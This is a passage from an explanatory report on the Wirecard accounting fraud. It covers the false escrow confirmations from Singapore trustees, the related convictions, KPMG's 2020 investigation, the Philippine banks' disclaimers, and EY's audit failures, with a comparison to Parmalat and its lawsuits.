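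Prosecution documents put the total at nearly €1.1 billion, while the police say "over" €1.1 billion, presumably because they rounded the same figure differently. The total covers letters for three financial years, so it probably counts some of the supposed money more than once and doesn't show the balance on any one day.

The letters took different routes. On 23 May 2016 Bellenhaus, a Wirecard manager, e-mailed the trustee, Shanmugaratnam, and asked him to confirm that he had been holding another €41.5 million as of 31 March. Bellenhaus supplied both the amount and the text. Shanmugaratnam prepared letters with this wording and e-mailed them back to Bellenhaus.

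In March 2017, at O'Sullivan's instigation, Shanmugaratnam issued five more. When the police first charged O'Sullivan, they described a letter that confirmed a balance of €86,382,983.30 at the end of December 2016 in an account that Citadelle did not have. A figure given to the cent is as easy to invent as a round one, even though it looks copied from a bank statement.

Bellenhaus testified that in later years he himself produced false bank statements, as well as balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. He said he passed them to Citadelle, which sent them on to EY. If this is true, Wirecard had come to use forged bank documents, as Parmalat did, but had a real third party deliver them.

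On 22 September 2025, after 26 days of hearings spread over 19 months, a Singapore district court convicted Shanmugaratnam on 13 charges of falsifying accounts and O'Sullivan on five charges of abetting him. According to the police, the court found that Shanmugaratnam had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and did so to keep his business relationship with O'Sullivan, Marsalek and Bellenhaus. Wirecard could be deceived even though two of its executives had supplied the wording, because many of its supervisory board members, accountants and shareholders did not know about the falsification.

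Before sentencing, Shanmugaratnam's lawyer argued that there was no evidence that Shanmugaratnam was directly involved in the cases linked to Marsalek and Bellenhaus (Alkhatib, 2025, *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years' jail for S'porean*). O'Sullivan's lawyer argued that nothing showed his client had profited. On 6 January 2026, the court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison, the most the prosecution had sought, and O'Sullivan to six and a half.

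Both men said they would appeal, so the convictions were not final when a judge revoked O'Sullivan's bail in March 2026. Alkhatib (2026, *Briton sentenced to jail in January over Wirecard-linked offences has bail revoked*) reports that investigators had found images of a Vanuatu passport and a second British passport on his phone.

The convictions don't cover every letter behind the audited accounts. The last of the 13 letters they do cover dates from April 2018, too early to support that year's accounts. Munich's civil courts have also examined a Citadelle confirmation for 31 December 2018.

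### A signatory who did not check

Like Citadelle, another Singapore firm called Strategic Corporate Investments sent Wirecard false letters. It belonged to O'Sullivan, but its sole director was Shanmugaratnam's brother, Thilagaratnam, who had agreed to take the post for $500 a month and stay out of the company's business. The Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* describes what he signed.

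Between December 2014 and September 2015, Wirecard paid €54.7 million into Strategic's bank account, and the money then went to various other parties. From 29 March 2016, the day of Citadelle's reversal, until April 2018, Wirecard's auditors asked how much Strategic was holding. Shanmugaratnam drafted seven letters in reply, giving balances between €29.9 million and €54.7 million. His brother signed them without looking at the account.

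Thilagaratnam pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence as a director, and in February 2024 a court sentenced him to four weeks in prison. The Singapore Police Force's *Update On Investigations And New Charges Relating To Wirecard* (2022) records that prosecutors charged O'Sullivan in May 2022 with abetting the falsification of Strategic letters. The court convicted him on five other charges.

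The letters from the two firms were worthless for different reasons. Shanmugaratnam had access to the accounts and misreported them. Thilagaratnam was the only person authorised to sign for Strategic's account, but he knew nothing about what was in it. An auditor who received his letter would have had a real signature from the person who appeared best placed to confirm the balance.

### Why the letters always matched the books

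Comparing a bank confirmation with the company's books is a useful check only if the two come from separate sources. KPMG examined Wirecard's booking journals and found that the confirmations and the book entries for the escrow balances came from the same source.

Wirecard had not recorded individual payments into the escrow accounts. Each quarter the trustee sent a letter that gave a single balance and no transactions, and Wirecard's accountants raised the figure in the books to match it with one entry. To illustrate with made-up figures, if the books showed €150 million and the new letter gave €190 million, they entered €40 million and treated that amount of the partners' debts as paid. Nobody could therefore match a particular payment with a particular debt.

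KPMG found no differences between the amounts in the books and the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY. Differences were very unlikely, because Wirecard had based its entries on the trustee's letters, so EY was in effect checking the letters against themselves. According to prosecutors in the Singapore case, Wirecard's executives wrote the text of at least some of the letters and the trustee put it on his letterhead, which means that Wirecard was booking balances its own executives had supplied.

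The perfect agreement could have made the auditors suspicious. Several partners supposedly paid hundreds of millions of euros into these accounts over three years. In real records of that kind, some payments are late or for the wrong amount, and banks charge fees. An auditor who asked for the list of payments behind one quarter's entry would have discovered that Wirecard had no such list.

KPMG also tried to trace the money. For 2016 to 2018, the books recorded about €1 billion in payments from the partners into escrow, but the only evidence for these was the trustee's letters. Another €85 million had gone into ordinary accounts at Wirecard Bank, where KPMG could trace it on bank statements.

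Even the €85 million is weaker evidence than it looks. Wirecard Bank was a subsidiary of Wirecard, so these statements also came from inside the group. They show that two of the partners paid in money, but not that the partners had earned it by processing cards for real merchants.

KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the trustee's bank "absolutely necessary" and asked for them, but never received any for 2016 to 2018. Wirecard said the trustee had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019 and no longer answered enquiries. It also said the money had by then moved to a new trustee and to banks in the Philippines.

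The other documents that KPMG received came from Wirecard or its partners. They were partners' statements, partners' confirmations of what they owed, screenshots of transaction volumes, and minutes of quarterly meetings at which Wirecard and the partners had supposedly reconciled their figures. Wirecard told KPMG that formal minutes existed only from 2018 onwards. But on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of its report, KPMG received minutes for 2016 and 2017 from EY. Either Wirecard had forgotten about records that its own auditor had, or someone had created them later. KPMG had no time to check whether the documents it received in those last days were authentic, and it didn't accuse anyone of making them up.

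KPMG could at least check the calculations against the contracts, in full or in part, for about 75% of the revenue from the partners. For another 12%, it could judge whether the total was plausible. These checks can reveal careless bookkeeping but not invented sales, because anyone who makes up a transaction volume can also multiply it by the correct commission rate.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed. As KPMG noted, its standard was stricter than an annual audit's, because forensic investigators trace chains of transactions back to their origin. But EY had faced the same gap in the evidence for several years. According to PYMNTS's *EY Under Scrutiny Over Wirecard Accounting Practices*, which relays FT reporting from June 2020, between 2016 and 2018, EY did not ask OCBC about the money and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

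### Why a direct reply was not enough

A direct exchange with the bank would have exposed Parmalat's forgery. EY's exchange with Citadelle in March 2016 was largely direct. EY sent its own request to Citadelle, which was a real firm, and according to prosecutors, Citadelle's director e-mailed his letters straight to EY. Nobody forged his letterhead or intercepted his mail, but the contents of the letters were false.

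Controlling the post protects an auditor from someone who impersonates the confirming party, but not from a confirming party that lies. It also doesn't reveal who drafted the reply. Marsalek and Bellenhaus were the source of the evidence that reached EY through Citadelle and appeared to originate in Singapore.

To check the balances without relying on the trustee, Citadelle, EY would have needed a reply from OCBC itself. This was harder to get than at Parmalat, because Citadelle was OCBC's customer and would have had to authorise the reply. EY later cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws as its reason for relying on the trustee, but it could still have asked Citadelle for authorisation. An honest trustee has little reason to refuse, so a refusal would have been informative.

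The letters contained little that EY could check. In a civil case over Wirecard's accounts, the Munich Higher Regional Court (2023) noted that Citadelle's confirmations gave no account numbers, although everyone involved could only have understood them to mean accounts at OCBC. The lower court, the Munich Regional Court I (2022), linked the confirmed sums to numbered accounts, so the numbers may have come from other documents. One of those numbers is almost identical to that of a real Citadelle account.

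For the end of 2017, the lower court lists confirmations of €327.5 million, €194 million, €141.4 million and €30 million, among others. The €327.5 million was supposedly in an account whose number matched that of a real Citadelle account, apart from one missing zero. The real account held about 2.4 million Singapore dollars. Two of Citadelle's other accounts held less than €3,000 each. The OCBC accounts that the court examined held a total of around €1.5 million at the end of 2017 and around €2 million at the end of 2018.

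## Why did bank statements, a branch visit and 200 million records not settle the question in 2020?

From 31 October 2019 to 27 April 2020, KPMG's investigators tried to find out whether Wirecard's escrow money and the business behind it were real. They obtained bank statements, spoken assurances from bank staff, confirmation letters and more than 200 million transaction records. Nearly all of this evidence came through Wirecard, its new trustee or people they had introduced, and none of it settled the question. The two banks that supposedly held the money settled it in June 2020, when they told EY that they could not match the account numbers.

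### A new trustee

Wirecard changed trustees soon after KPMG started work. Wirecard said that Citadelle, the old trustee, had recommended a law firm in the Philippines, which took over the money and placed it in accounts at two Philippine banks. Wirecard later put the sum at €1.9 billion. KPMG asked how Wirecard had vetted the firm and received nothing. Wirecard's management board did not approve the appointment until 20 February 2020, about three months after the handover, and there was no sign in the minutes that the board had considered anyone else. There was no new written contract, just an agreement between the two trustees that the new one would take over from the old.

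The change of trustee also made it harder to ask about earlier years. Alexander Geschonneck, who ran KPMG's investigation, testified to the German parliament's inquiry in November 2020. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 8. Sitzung* (2020), he said KPMG had asked Wirecard to arrange a meeting with Citadelle. Wirecard reported back that Citadelle did not want to talk, because the bad press was hurting its business. KPMG never had direct contact with Citadelle. Yet Florian Toncar, a member of the inquiry, pointed out that the law firm Fieldfisher had received a reply from Citadelle, though it only referred the firm to the new trustee. KPMG may have missed little by not writing to Citadelle itself, but it had relied on Wirecard both to pass on its request and to report the response.

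If the money had really moved from Singapore to Manila, OCBC's statements would have shown it leaving at about the time the Philippine statements showed it arriving. KPMG received documents only for the Philippine side of the transfer.

### Bank statements without Wirecard's name

Geschonneck received the first document shortly before a supervisory board meeting on 19 February. It looked to him like a printout from an old banking computer, and it did not name the beneficial owner, the person or company for whom the account holder holds the money. He said it was not enough. A second document arrived with a letterhead. KPMG objected again, and a third arrived.

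A bank's records don't change because an investigator is dissatisfied, but a forger could learn from each objection what the next document had to contain. An honest company might also send better documents as it learns what the investigator needs.

The statements KPMG describes covered four accounts, two at each bank, all in the new trustee's name. Each showed a €1,000 deposit in early December 2019 and one further transfer on 16 December. Wirecard's name was not on any of them. Even if genuine, the statements would have shown only that a lawyer in Manila controlled some money, not that it belonged to Wirecard or that the partners had earned it by processing card payments.

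KPMG couldn't tell whether the statements were genuine, because almost everything it received was an electronic copy. It disclosed that it had assumed the copies matched the originals. An examiner can test the paper and ink of an original, but a scan preserves little more than its appearance. The reliable way to check a statement is to ask the bank that supposedly issued it.

This assumption was probably wrong for at least one set of documents. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), which cites people familiar with the matter, Stephan von Erffa admitted forging documents KPMG had requested. The documents concerned a €50 million payment Wirecard had received and went to both KPMG and EY. Von Erffa denied any involvement in the wider fraud.

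### The visit to Manila

On 4 March 2020, two of KPMG's German investigators and a local colleague visited the trustee's office and a branch of each bank. Jan Marsalek and two other Wirecard employees went with them. Geschonneck was not there, so his testimony relies on his colleagues' written record and what they told him.

The meeting with the trustee lasted about an hour. He talked about his career and legal specialities, and confirmed that he had opened accounts for Wirecard, but could not say for which Wirecard companies. He produced no documents but promised to send them later. The only sum he mentioned was the opening deposit, which Geschonneck remembered as about €1,000.

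Each branch visit took only minutes. At one branch, a man told Geschonneck's colleagues that accounts existed. They had the impression that he ran the branch because he introduced himself as the manager. At the other, they spoke to an employee who had briefly attended the meeting with the trustee and whose name was on the first written confirmation, received weeks earlier. According to KPMG's report, an employee at one bank said the balances were held for Wirecard. When the investigators asked for something in writing, they were told that all the records were at head office.

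Visiting real banks proved little on its own, because the investigators had no independent evidence that the people they spoke to could see the account records or had authority to answer for the bank. The bank employees may have answered in good faith, or may have repeated what the trustee or Wirecard had told them.

Geschonneck told the inquiry that the trip had produced no new findings. Danyal Bayaz, another member, objected that returning without proof of such a large sum was itself a finding. He had a point, because a trustee who held the money could have shown his visitors an account balance within the hour.

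### Letters to EY and a missing €1,000

Less than two weeks after the visit, EY had the written evidence that KPMG had been asking for. Confirmations from both banks, dated 16 and 17 March, named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners of the money. KPMG saw only scans, which EY passed on. KPMG wanted its own confirmations directly from the departments that handle such requests, but these never arrived, and the reason given was the spread of the coronavirus.

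When KPMG compared the confirmation letters with the bank statements, it found that at one of the two banks, the confirmed balance of each account was €1,000 lower than the statements implied. KPMG was told that the trustee had opened each account with €1,000 of his own money, which the statements included but the confirmations left out because they covered only Wirecard's share.

The explanation fits the figures, and the discrepancy may have made the letters more convincing, since a forger would presumably copy the balance from the statement. But the explanation implies that the bank tracked who owned which part of the money, even though the bank's statements for the same accounts did not name Wirecard. Only the bank could have confirmed that it did so. KPMG reported the explanation but did not settle whether the letters were reliable.

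### The December 2019 data

Wirecard said it could supply original transaction data for 2019, but not for earlier years. It said it had moved the partners' processing onto its own platform that year and no longer needed their help. The supervisory board extended the investigation to cover December 2019. On 15 April 2020, KPMG received more than 200 million card payment records, covering 863 merchant accounts and three currencies.

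KPMG added up the payments and compared the totals with the partners' settlements, which stated what each partner had processed and owed. The totals differed by at most 0.017%, and the settlements agreed with Wirecard's books. KPMG also examined the spread of the amounts, the largest and smallest payments, and which fields were blank. At that stage, it had found nothing that raised significant doubts about the data's authenticity.

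However, invented data could have passed the same tests. Someone who makes up a month of card payments can add them up and issue a settlement for the total. They can also choose the total first and have a computer generate payments that add up to it. The number of records makes little difference, because a program that can generate 200 invented payments can also generate 200 million.

Like Citadelle's letters and Wirecard's books, the settlements and the transaction records may not have been independent. By December 2019, the processing supposedly ran on Wirecard's platform, so both may have come from the same database. Wirecard told KPMG that in earlier years it had tolerated differences of up to 5% between settlements and transaction data, nearly 300 times the largest difference in December 2019. If both sets of figures now had a single source, one would expect them to match this closely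 whether or not the payments were real.

The strength of a match like this as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the business were real, compared with how likely it would be if someone had invented it. Suppose, for illustration, that a real business would match this closely 90% of the time and a careful forgery 95% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now put the chance of a real business at 90 ÷ (90 + 95), or about 49%, barely changed from 50%.

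Wirecard also gave KPMG the names of 33 companies behind its customer labels for 2019. KPMG found 32 of them in company registers. It found a cosmetics importer with almost the same name at the remaining company's address. A register entry can show that a company exists, but not that it used Wirecard's partners to process its payments.

The merchants were a better source, because they had their own records and no obvious reason to lie. KPMG wrote to some of them, and Geschonneck testified that one replied, saying it had processed none of the transactions KPMG asked about. Suppose a real customer would send such a denial 2% of the time, perhaps by mistake, and a company whose name had been misused would send one 80% of the time. If the probability that the merchant was a real customer was 50% before the reply, it would be about 2% afterward. With these made-up figures, one merchant's reply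 is far stronger evidence than the match across 200 million records.

KPMG did not overstate what the data showed. When it issued its report, it had not finished examining how Wirecard had extracted the records, and it had not yet checked the settlements against the contracts or matched them with payments into escrow. It drew no conclusions about the rest of 2019 or about 2016 to 2018. Wirecard had, by Geschonneck's account, encouraged it to look at 2019 on the reasoning that whatever was there at the end had perhaps been there earlier too, but KPMG refused to make that inference.

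Later testimony suggests one possible source of such data. Oliver Bellenhaus told the Munich court that staff had rented space in a Dubai hotel and generated fake transactions there for an audit, according to BusinessLIVE (2022). That audit may or may not have been KPMG's investigation. Lawyers for Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, accused Bellenhaus of deleting data from servers in Dubai that would have proved the Asian business existed. According to PYMNTS, Bellenhaus denied this and said he had shut the servers down after auditors used them.

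### An "obstacle to the investigation"

KPMG reported on 27 April that it could not establish whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed or were correct. It called this an "obstacle to the investigation", adapting a term that German auditors use when they lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. It blamed weaknesses in Wirecard's organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. In an annual audit, an auditor in this position can qualify the opinion or refuse to give one.

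Jens Zimmermann, another member of the inquiry, repeated a blunter view he had heard, that if KPMG tries for half a year to confirm that accounts exist and fails, there are no accounts. This is a reasonable judgement of probability. Missing evidence means little when it would be hard to produce, but a bank can easily confirm a balance, and Wirecard had good reason to want it to. Still, KPMG had no proof of fraud, and it had seen documents that would have supported Wirecard if they were genuine. Geschonneck said KPMG had let the report and the facts speak for themselves.

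KPMG's caution allowed Wirecard to present the findings as good news. On 22 April, five days before the report, Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no evidence for the public allegations of balance-sheet manipulation. Geschonneck testified that this did not match what KPMG wrote. Accounting Today's *Ex-Wirecard CEO said he updated markets to best of his knowledge* reports that prosecutors cite in their indictment an e-mail and a call in which a KPMG partner warned Braun beforehand that the announcement would be wrong and misleading. Braun denies all charges. After the report came out, he said publicly that it largely cleared him, although Geschonneck named him as the main source of objections to it inside Wirecard.

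### The banks' answer

After the Manila trip, KPMG decided to write to the banks themselves instead of relying on the branches, to ask whether the accounts existed, how much they held and who the beneficial owner was. It received no confirmation. Geschonneck understood from a video conference with EY in late April that EY had apparently written to the banks too. It is unclear which departments EY contacted or how it found them, but its enquiries eventually produced an answer that the banks' managements stood behind.

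Wirecard was due to publish its 2019 results on 18 June 2020. Instead, it announced that both banks had told EY that the account numbers "could not be assigned". *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020) reports that the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, also said publicly that Wirecard was not a client. That statement would have proved little on its own, because the trustee would have been the client for a genuine escrow account. The reply about the account numbers was much harder to reconcile with genuine accounts. BDO's chief executive, Nestor Tan, added that the document he had seen was false and carried forged signatures of bank officers.

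Tan blamed "a rogue employee" (Batino, Barnert and Syed, 2020, *A 'rogue employee,' forged signatures*). If he was right, someone inside a real bank helped deceive the auditors. Brian Fox, who founded an electronic confirmation service, described this method to Kahn (2020, *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*). An insider may have access to the bank's letterhead or e-mail but is rarely authorised to confirm balances, so the fraudster has to steer the auditor's request to the insider. Fox had a service to sell, but his description fits what BDO reported. It also explains why a request to the right department could succeed where visits and letters had failed.

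Wirecard's account of the money changed over the next four days. On 18 June, it said there were indications that someone had falsified the balances to deceive EY. Its board filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown, and Braun said it was unclear whether anyone had defrauded the company. That day Wirecard still released preliminary 2019 figures, showing revenue up 37.5% to €2.8 billion and net profit of €482 million. Overnight, Braun said that Wirecard might have been the victim of a substantial fraud. The company also suspended Marsalek. A person familiar with the matter told Batino and her colleagues that Marsalek had spent two days trying to reach the banks and trustees to recover the money.

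By the morning of 19 June, Wirecard's shares had lost 71% of their value in two days. Lenders could withdraw up to €2 billion in loans if the company did not publish audited accounts that day. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that, without the missing money, Wirecard had only about €220 million in available cash.

Until 22 June, Wirecard had described the €1.9 billion as missing, which implied that it had once existed. That day, it conceded that the money had probably never existed. This was far more damaging than a theft, because if the partners had never paid the money into escrow, the revenue behind it was probably false too. According to The Irish Times, Wirecard admitted before its collapse that half of its stated revenue did not exist. It filed for insolvency on 25 June.

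## Should the auditors have caught the forgeries?

EY should probably have caught Wirecard's false balances years before the company collapsed. The German audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties in three successive audits, and the bank that supposedly held the money could have disproved the balances. The answer differs for Parmalat's two audit firms, because Italian authorities indicted two Grant Thornton partners over the fraud, while the complaint against Deloitte was that it failed to notice it.

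### The auditors' defence

When Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, EY's German firm blamed "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud, involving multiple parties around the world". It said even very thorough audit work might miss a fraud that relied on collusion, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard auditors say ‘elaborate’ fraud led to missing billions*. Christian Orth, the firm's professional practice director, later told the parliamentary inquiry that a group of criminals had deceived everyone, including EY, as The National reported. Grant Thornton's Italian firm also said that Parmalat had deceived it.

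This defence has some force. A manager who lies alone usually leaves contradictions between their story and other people's records, which auditors look for, but accomplices can make the records agree. Tapestry Networks' *Corporate fraud* (2022), a paper on Wirecard for the chairs of company audit committees, also warns that collusion among top managers is hard to uncover. Wirecard had a real trustee in Singapore who wrote to EY directly. KPMG worked to a stricter standard for six months and still could not establish whether the business was real. The German financial regulator banned bets against Wirecard's shares in 2019, which made the company's complaints about its critics more credible. EY's own enquiries eventually exposed the fraud.

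But EY's statement was about false confirmations in the 2019 audit, which it never signed off. By then the money was supposedly in the Philippines, where someone inside a bank may have helped the fraudsters. The known collusion in the 2015 to 2018 audits was narrower: the Singapore court convicted Citadelle's director and his client O'Sullivan, but nobody from the trustee's bank, OCBC. Collusion defeats a check only if the person the auditor asks is part of it, and EY did not ask OCBC.

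### Did bank secrecy stop EY from asking?

The Irish Times reported that EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws to explain why it relied on the trustee. Singapore's Banking Act forbids banks to disclose customer information unless the customer gives written permission. Citadelle, as OCBC's customer, could have given that permission, and Wirecard could have insisted on it, since the money was supposed to be Wirecard's.

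Citadelle would presumably have refused or stalled. Secrecy would not have been a valid reason, because Citadelle could waive it. Unless EY found adequate evidence elsewhere, it would have had to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

One alternative was to ask Wirecard to move a large sum out of escrow into an account in its own name, at a bank that EY could contact directly. EY had let Wirecard report the escrow balances as cash on the basis that it could free the money within three months. It would therefore have been hard for Wirecard to argue that the money had to stay in escrow as security for its partners.

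EY's later experience also weakens the secrecy argument. The Philippines also has strict bank secrecy laws, yet in June 2020 two banks there told EY that they could not match the account numbers. A bank can say that an account does not exist without revealing anything about a real customer's balance. OCBC might have disclosed less, but EY could not have known that without asking.

### What investigators found in EY's files

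Martin Wambach of Rödl & Partner led the accountants who examined EY's files for the German parliament. They had from 15 March to 15 April 2021, and could work only on weekdays, on sealed laptops in EY's Berlin office. They could not download anything. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reports that the files came to 90 gigabytes, including 40,000 e-mails.

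The team concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016 and did not judge whether any audit as a whole had been proper. Rödl & Partner followed the profession's rule of "not documented, not done", so they did not count work that EY had not written down. They also acknowledged that other documents might exist that would have changed their findings.

Rödl & Partner's report describes how EY saw danger signs and then failed to follow them up. In the 2014 audit, EY called in its own forensic investigators, which Rödl & Partner considered unusual for a regular audit. One of the companies they looked into was PayEasy, the Philippine partner that supplied about 14% of Wirecard's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation that year. A colleague in Manila went to PayEasy's address and found that it had moved out. The Philippine companies regulator could not say whether PayEasy was still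 active, and the phone number on file was always busy.

Wirecard's managers then forwarded reassuring e-mails from PayEasy, and EY's memo on the check recorded no objections. Rödl & Partner thought the doubt about whether PayEasy existed could have been an obstacle to the audit.

German standards also require auditors to look for signs of fraud. Rödl & Partner found no documented analysis of such signs in the files for 2015 and 2016. EY had listed inflated revenue as a risk but left out the risk that managers would override the company's controls, which the standard requires auditors to assume.

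Wirecard's profit margins were one such sign. In third-party acquiring (TPA), partner firms did much of the work, yet Wirecard's gross margin was well above its own bank's margin on processing cards, and it was rising while the bank's was falling. Wirecard explained this by saying that the TPA merchants were high-risk. But according to EY's papers, Wirecard had never had to cover a loss under its guarantees to the partners. The lack of losses should also have raised doubts about the escrow accounts, which Wirecard had justified as security against such losses.

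EY's papers contradicted each other about whether the escrow money counted as cash. In one working paper for 2015, EY concluded that it did not, because its use was restricted. In a later memo, EY accepted it as cash on the grounds that Wirecard could get a bank guarantee to serve as security instead. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in the files that Wirecard had such a guarantee or could have obtained one. Counting the money as cash made Wirecard's balance sheet look much stronger to outsiders.

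EY was more careful with SIX Payment Services, an ordinary supplier that processed payments for Wirecard's banking subsidiary, than with the TPA partners. It used formal reports on SIX's controls. The TPA partners did similar work, and Wirecard booked revenue based on the figures they sent. But Rödl & Partner found no sign in the files for 2014 to 2016 that EY had considered whether the partners' controls needed testing too.

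EY's 2016 audit of Wirecard ended with many questions open. A whistleblower had alleged accounting manipulation and an attempt by Wirecard staff to bribe an auditor in India. According to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*, Wirecard's board had commissioned an inquiry, called Project Ring, from a separate EY anti-fraud team. The inquiry had produced only interim results when the audit opinion was due in spring 2017. Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* (2021) reports that the audit had raised about 20 issues. EY signed after receiving late answers from Wirecard's board, without obtaining documents to support them.

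In an addendum on the 2018 audit, Rödl & Partner describe an opportunity EY missed that did not involve foreign banks. Wirecard had bought the payment platforms of two partners, Al Alam and Senjo, effective 1 January 2018. EY could have examined the platforms because its client owned them, but it did not carry out an IT audit of them. According to The Irish Times' account of the addendum, EY seems to have verified the TPA revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. EY has repeatedly said that its auditors worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith".

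Wambach's team advised a parliamentary committee, but the audit regulator, Apas, could impose penalties. On 31 March 2023, Apas decided that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", which include listed companies. EY could still renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

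Apas published its reasoning on 19 April 2024. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times* (FT), reports that Apas found "grave" and "repeated" violations in both the audit work and EY's quality control. People with direct knowledge of the investigation told the FT, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that Apas considered EY at least negligent in its audits, and in some cases grossly so. Apas did not establish criminal intent. EY appealed against the sanctions but later dropped the appeal, saying that it did not agree with all of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings.

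EY therefore broke the rules in its 2016 to 2018 audits, according to the regulator that enforces them. The regulator's decision includes no breach for 2014 or 2015, but Wambach criticized those audits too. The criticism of the 2015 audit matters most for the escrow accounts, because that audit was the first to include them and the trustee briefly denied holding the money during it.

### Would a better audit have exposed the fraud?

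Some of EY's omissions may have made no difference. If EY had written a careful memo on the signs of fraud and then accepted the same letters, Wirecard would still have received a clean opinion. An answer from OCBC would have mattered far more, because Citadelle's real accounts there held a tiny fraction of what Wirecard claimed.

Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial, said in court that EY "could have handled it differently" and that the affair would then have come to light more than a year earlier. The trial concerns Wirecard's managers, so his remark is not a ruling on EY, but he had heard far more of the evidence than most critics.

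The fraudsters might have found a way around a request to OCBC. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, testified that he forged bank statements, and EY received false confirmations in the name of two Philippine banks in March 2020. With enough warning, Wirecard might have tried to divert EY's letter or recruit someone at OCBC. But the Philippine forgeries lasted only three months before the banks disowned the accounts, and each extra accomplice would have made the secret harder to keep.

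EY could also have stopped the fraud without proving it. Wirecard's loans depended on audited accounts, as its collapse in 2020 showed. If EY had withheld its opinion in 2017 because it could not verify the escrow balances, Wirecard would have had to produce the money or explain to its lenders why it could not.

Schirp & Partner's *Wirecard and EY*, a statement by lawyers campaigning for investors, reports that Citadelle's director testified in Singapore that EY's auditors were gullible and had accepted forged documents without any checks. He was on trial for falsifying those documents, so he had a strong motive to shift the blame. The bank balances are much better evidence against EY than his opinion of its auditors.

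### Why did EY not press harder?

The files show what EY did more clearly than why, but they give reasonable evidence of time pressure. In late March 2017, EY was still demanding information about overdue debts as a condition of a clean opinion, and the supervisory board was due to meet about the accounts on 5 April. A missing document is harder to request a week before publication than in November, because asking for it can mean delaying a listed company's accounts and alarming its shareholders.

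The files also show that EY deferred to management. From 2015 to 2017, EY noticed that Wirecard's accounts left out a required breakdown of overdue debts. For 2016 these debts came to €55.3 million, above EY's own materiality threshold, but EY decided that the omission was immaterial. Rödl & Partner could not follow EY's reasoning. EY was similarly deferential when the press criticized Wirecard, attributing the reports in its files to journalists' presumed ignorance of the business model.

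EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade, and each clean opinion made later doubts harder to raise. An auditor who discovered in 2018 that the escrow money did not exist would have had to explain why the firm had accepted it in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Past opinions can also mislead an honest auditor, who may take the lack of earlier problems as evidence that the client is sound. EY looked into the accounting irregularities that the FT reported in early 2019. According to Orth, EY concluded that the wrongdoing was limited to individuals in Singapore and found no evidence against the top managers in Germany.

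The most familiar explanation is that a company pays its auditor and can replace it. Apas did not establish intent, so it did not find that the auditors knowingly signed false accounts to keep a client. But wanting to keep the client could have made them slightly more willing to accept a weak answer, even if no one decided to ignore a fraud. This is plausible but would be very hard to prove from working papers.

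### Grant Thornton, Deloitte and the Parmalat lawsuits

Enrico Bondi, Parmalat's administrator, sued both of its audit firms. According to Risk.net's *Parmalat points finger at banks*, he claimed that Grant Thornton had known about the fraud and that Deloitte should have known.

The criminal cases in Italy partly support the first claim. By 2009, a court had sentenced Maurizio Bianchi, one of the two indicted partners of Grant Thornton's Italian firm. In December 2008, a Milan court had convicted the firm, among others, after it left the international network and renamed itself Italaudit. An auditor who took part in a fraud cannot claim that it deceived him, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether Bianchi should have caught the forgery.

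Deloitte had a better excuse, because another firm had audited the subsidiary with the false bank account. Even so, the account supposedly held close to €4 billion, and Deloitte's staff had raised concerns about other parts of the group. Deloitte settled with Parmalat for $149 million in January 2007, which avoided a ruling on whether it had been negligent. Parmalat's lawsuit against Grant Thornton was still pending when the American magazine CFO later listed the company's US cases.

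The American case against Grant Thornton depended on whether a company run by fraudsters can sue its auditor. Courts generally refuse to help one wrongdoer recover money from another, a rule called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"). A company acts through its managers, so if the managers committed fraud for the company, the law may treat the company as a wrongdoer too. In 2009 Judge Lewis Kaplan accepted this argument and dismissed Bondi's claims against Grant Thornton's international and American firms.

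The case for such a bar is that Parmalat benefited from the fraud, since the false accounts helped it raise billions from lenders. It would be odd for the company to collect damages for a deception its own leaders organised. The case against it is that those leaders were gone by the time Bondi sued, and any money he won would have gone largely to creditors they had cheated. A strict bar would also protect auditors most in the worst frauds, which involve the people at the top, even though much of the reason for having an outside auditor is to check on those people.

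The second argument seems stronger when the auditor was merely careless, because a careless auditor has failed at the job the company paid for. It is harder to apply when the auditor was an accomplice, since both sides then took part in the wrong. But even then, the bar leaves the loss with creditors who did nothing wrong. An appeals court vacated Kaplan's ruling in 2012 because it thought the case belonged in a state court, and it did not decide this question.

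### The cases still open in Germany

Wirecard's shareholders have little prospect of recovering their money from the company. Fiedler (2025) reports in *BGH* that about 50,000 of them had claimed €8.5 billion from an insolvency estate of €650 million. The whole estate would have covered less than 8% of that. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled that they could not rank alongside ordinary creditors. Reiter and Kleinmann (2026) explain in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate* that shareholders will be paid only if money is left after those creditors are paid.

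This makes EY an obvious target, and both shareholders and Wirecard's administrator have sued it for billions. According to the FT, German law would cap EY's liability at €4 million unless a court finds criminal intent, so proving gross negligence would not be enough to recover most of the losses.

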